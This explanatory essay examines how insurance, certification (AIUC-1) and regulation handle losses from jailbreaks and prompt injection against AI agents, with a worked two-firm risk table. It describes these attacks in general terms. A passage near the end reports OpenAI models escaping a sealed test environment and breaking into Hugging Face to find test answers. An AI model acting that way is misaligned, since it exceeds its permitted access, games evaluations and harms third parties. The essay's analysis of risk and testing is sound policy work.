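Many American insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover claims from people a business has harmed. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, a definition that fits nearly every chatbot and AI agent.

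The wording does not distinguish between accidents and attacks, so a company with this exclusion would have no cover under the policy if its chatbot gave dangerous advice, whether by mistake or because a user had jailbroken it. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured. An insurer could use it to refuse a claim if an attacker planted instructions for the insured company's own AI agent, but apparently not if the attacker used his own AI model to break into the company's network. ISO's form does not specify whose AI has to cause the harm, so an insurer might invoke it in both cases.

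It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed to use them in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Approval lets insurers use the exclusions but does not require them to, and AIG says it has no current plans to use them. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

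### Does a planted email count as a break-in?

A cyber policy seems the natural one to claim on after a prompt injection, but it may not cover the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats to AI systems with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. It notes that cyber cover may depend on whether the attacker gained "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and that whether a prompt injection counts is unsettled. The attacker may only have sent an email, which anyone may do, and the company's own agent then opened files it had permission to open. A jailbreak fits the phrase even less well, because the user often has a valid account.

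Specialist policies cover AI losses explicitly, but many are designed for accidents. CSIS describes several. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed target. This is a sensible way to insure against failures in ordinary use, but a successful attack may hardly change average accuracy. If an attacker diverts one of the 100,000 payments an agent makes in a year, the error rate rises by 0.001 percentage points, however large that payment was.

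Armilla sells cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for underperformance, false model outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. AXA XL extended its cyber policies to cover data poisoning, in which somebody deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from, which shows that insurers can name a specific attack in a policy. That cover is only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

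It is unclear from these descriptions whether an insurer would pay for losses from a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer named it in public material or used a term broad enough to include it, such as "AI agent failure". They warn that an insurer's marketing can differ from its contracts, and that they would have found much less cover with a stricter count. A careful buyer would want both attacks named in the contract.

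### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's insurance requires certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) names the company's founders as Rune Kvist (previously at Anthropic), Brandon Wang, and Rajiv Dattani (previously at METR, which evaluates AI models). Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards, works with the company to fix them, and then attacks the system. An outside auditor (Schellman was the first) reviews the evidence.

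The standard addresses both jailbreaking and prompt injection. AIUC reproduces the July 2026 requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. One requirement calls for adversarial testing at least every quarter and lists both attacks among its examples. Others call for companies to detect hostile inputs, limit how fast anyone can send queries, and restrict what the agent can do with its tools. For the gravest misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a company must "implement or document" guardrails, so documentation alone may be enough to comply.

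An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests each quarter, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. But the testing requirement lists only broad kinds of attack, without specifying methods, the attacker's skill, the number of attempts or a pass mark. A tester could apparently satisfy it either by trying each scenario once with old attacks or by spending a week adapting new ones.

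Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company whose agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category, to earn the certificate. Even if all 417 tests in one category were independent attacks and none succeeded, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 0.7%. An agent that fails 0.5% of such tests would pass all 417 about 12% of the time.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises a different concern, about conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible, while the applicant chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to the rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified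 agents caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to test well, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

A standardised benchmark would remove some of this discretion. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes one that runs the same set of jailbreaks on every system and compares each system's results with its ordinary behaviour. Buyers would know which methods the testers used and could compare products fairly. But the twelve broken defences showed that resistance to a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

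### Two firms with the same agent

Suppose two firms deploy the same agent and each hostile attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Firm A faces 20 attempts a year, which gives it a 9.5% chance of at least one breach. Firm B faces 2,000, which raises the chance to over 99.9%. If each breach costs $50,000, Firm A can expect to lose $5,000 a year and Firm B $500,000.

Firm B can reduce its losses without changing the model. Monitoring might identify hostile senders and block 90% of attempts before they reach the agent. A payment limit might cap the damage from each breach at $5,000.

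| Firm | Attempts that reach the agent | Chance of at least one breach | Expected breaches | Loss per breach | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9.5% | 0.1 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| B | 2,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| B with monitoring | 200 | 63% | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| B with a payment limit | 2,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| B with both | 200 | 63% | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

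An insurer would charge somewhat more than the expected loss, to cover its expenses and the risk of a bad year. With both controls, Firm B should pay about as much as Firm A, although Firm B is far more likely to suffer a breach. Without the controls, Firm B can hardly buy insurance. For example, if the policy paid at most $100,000 a year, Firm B would almost certainly collect the full amount, so the insurer would have to charge at least $100,000.

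The model's developer would probably pay little of this. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Firm B had paid $30,000 in fees in that period, it could recover at most $30,000 of its $500,000 in expected losses.

The example assumes that attempts are independent. Real success rates rise more slowly with repetition, because some goals are much harder than others. Attackers also copy one another. Suppose all 2,000 attempts on Firm B use the same text, which has a 0.5% chance of working on this agent. If it works once, it works every time. The average is still ten breaches a year, but Firm B would have none in 199 years out of 200 and 2,000 in the other. Those 2,000 breaches would cost $100 million unless somebody stepped in.

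The number of attempts can also vary. A firm whose agent can move large sums is a more attractive target, so a payment limit may also reduce the number of attacks. AIUC recommends that banks track much the same things as those in the table, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make and how long it takes to detect a mistake.

### The case for insurers as safety inspectors

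In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers have commercial reasons to make AI safer. Insurers profit from measuring risk accurately and keeping losses down, so they write standards, pay for safety research and inspect their customers. The paper cites the fire insurers who encouraged brick houses in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, the insurers who funded Underwriters Laboratories, and the American car insurers who set up a crash-testing institute. All three authors have a commercial interest, since Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout works for it.

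Those insurers mostly covered accidents. A brick wall resists fire just as well after everyone has learned how it was built, but a filter may stop working once attackers have studied it. Burglary insurance is a better precedent for attacks, and it gives the argument some support because burglary insurers rewarded alarms and watchmen they could check.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) answers the objection that AI insurers have no past losses to learn from. Insurers can red-team a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with the first nuclear power plants. This is a good answer to half of the problem. A red team could estimate the 0.5% in the example, at least for its own methods, but it couldn't tell Firm A from Firm B.

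Trout also expects AI risk to have "less of this adversarial element" than cyber risk, unless AI systems scheme against their creators. That seems right for false statements and biased hiring decisions, but jailbreaks and prompt injections involve an adversary by definition. An insurer could price accidents well but attacks badly, so pricing them separately would be wise. Trout adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size and scale of deployment would discourage excessive risk. Such premiums would probably reflect some of the difference between the two firms, but they would give Firm B no reason to install monitoring.

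Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates, and that this is most likely where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. AIUC did not fund the research.

A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for may spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and there is a 1% chance each year that someone misuses its model to cause $10 billion of harm. A safeguard that halves this chance would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, but it would save the developer only $5 million a year because the developer can't lose more than it has. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, but an insurer liable for the full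 $10 billion would want it installed.

Trout concludes that insurance would work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. He thinks governments would have to require this insurance, ideally from a mutual insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary.

Deliberate misuse complicates the calculation because protecting one model may only send attackers to another, as with terrorist targets. A mutual insurer covering all the leading developers would pay whichever of their models was attacked, so it would have a reason to protect them all. Deliberate misuse therefore strengthens the case for a mutual, although it could do nothing about downloadable models from companies outside it.

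### The sceptics and the cyber record

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. According to CSIS's summary of their evidence, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked security superficially and inconsistently, and reimbursed so many ransoms that they arguably financed ransomware gangs. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents because they don't expect insurers to produce it.

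Their precedent resembles jailbreaks and prompt injection more than house fires or car crashes do, since most of the losses came from people who adapted to the defences. Trout replies that scans and required controls have recently improved cyber insurance, and that the business is profitable. But profit is weak evidence that insurers prevent harm. An insurer that charged Firm B $1 million a year and paid out $500,000 could make a good profit without preventing any breaches.

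Trout concedes that insurers sometimes make learning harder. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The same practice after a prompt injection could be very damaging, because the attack might work on many other companies' agents until someone reported it to the developer.

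### Licensed verifiers and a federal backstop

CSIS accepts much of this criticism and wants governments to build the verification system that cyber insurers lacked. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would check AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers need not rely on customers' own statements. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and paid for the CSIS report. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. A draft bill in Congress would require large developers to hire a verifier and undergo a check every six months.

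Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will look for a cooperative one. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules address dishonesty, but even an honest test of resistance to attack can mislead, because a developer could hire the verifier with the weakest red team, which would find fewer failures. The licensing authority could reduce this problem by having every verifier attack the same reference system first.

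The legal protection a developer gains by passing a check could also continue after the result is out of date. Under an Ohio bill, as CSIS describes it, a verified developer would be presumed not liable for harms in the category checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed risks discovered later. If someone published a new jailbreak the week after the check, a developer that openly admitted the problem but did not fix it might keep its protection.

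CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop, modelled on nuclear insurance, for losses too large for insurers. Private insurers would pay first, then all the developers together through charges after the event, and the government last. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million for the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions for the second. With a $20 billion pool, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion loss. Because developers would share the second layer, they would help pay for attacks on their rivals' models, which would give them a reason to press one another for better safeguards.

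Congress would have to define which events qualify, and CSIS suggests a "defined category of foundation model failure". If that category excluded misuse, the backstop would not cover an attack by a terrorist who jailbroke a model to build a weapon. If it included misuse, the same attack might also qualify under the federal terrorism programme, and lawyers could argue for years about which programme should pay.

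### Very little loss data, and shared models

CSIS illustrates the range of AI losses with a CAD 812 award over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup using a fake video of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. None of these cases came from a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In the Arup case, the criminals used AI to deceive people rather than deceiving an AI system. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers about AI risk were based on opinion rather than data.

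CSIS would start with a national database of AI incidents, and argues that companies could share reports of these more freely than reports of cyber incidents. A report that a model invented a medical code, for example, doesn't help attackers. But a report of a successful jailbreak might contain a working method, so the database would need to separate what insurers can see (the date, the loss and the attacker's effort) from the attack itself, which only the developer needs.

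Some incidents would be hard for insurers to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills in a sealed environment, and the models escaped to look for the test answers. To Hugging Face this was a deliberate intrusion, but nobody at OpenAI had intended it. An insurer that excludes deliberate acts would have to decide whether an AI model can commit one.

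A single attack could hit many policyholders. Leung and colleagues think the clearest new problem for insurers is that so many companies depend on a few models. Suppose an insurer sold 100 policies with AIUC's $50 million limit, all for agents built on one model, and charged $500,000 a year for each. It would collect $50 million a year in premiums but could owe $5 billion, or 100 years of premiums, within a week.

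Certificates can share a weakness too. Limebear reports that companies building agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met, and that one of them, an Italian property website, earned its certificate in four weeks. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but if the tests of the shared platform missed an attack, every certificate that relied on them would be wrong. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

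### Certifying a level of effort

Certifiers could state how much attack effort an AI system has withstood, as safe makers state how many minutes a safe has resisted a break-in. Suppose a buyer wants to know that an attacker with 200 attempts at one goal, such as getting the agent to pay a stranger, has less than a 10% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.053%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 5,700 independent attempts without a success. ElevenLabs' agents went through slightly more tests, but these were spread over 14 categories. Certifiers could make such a statement with a similar amount of testing if they concentrated on one or two actions that could cause large losses.

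That figure would apply only to attackers who use the tested methods. For attackers who adapt, a certificate could instead state a red team's experience and how much time and money it spent without success, for example 40 hours and $10,000 of computing spent trying to get the agent to pay a stranger. The certifier would also have to say which model, tools and permissions the agent had. AIUC already recommends a new assessment when any of these or the threat changes, so a newly published attack could end the certificate early.

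Companies certified under AIUC-1 are supposed to restrict access to their test cases, which is sensible while the attacks in them still work. The certifier could publish the red team's skill, budget and number of attempts without revealing the attacks themselves.
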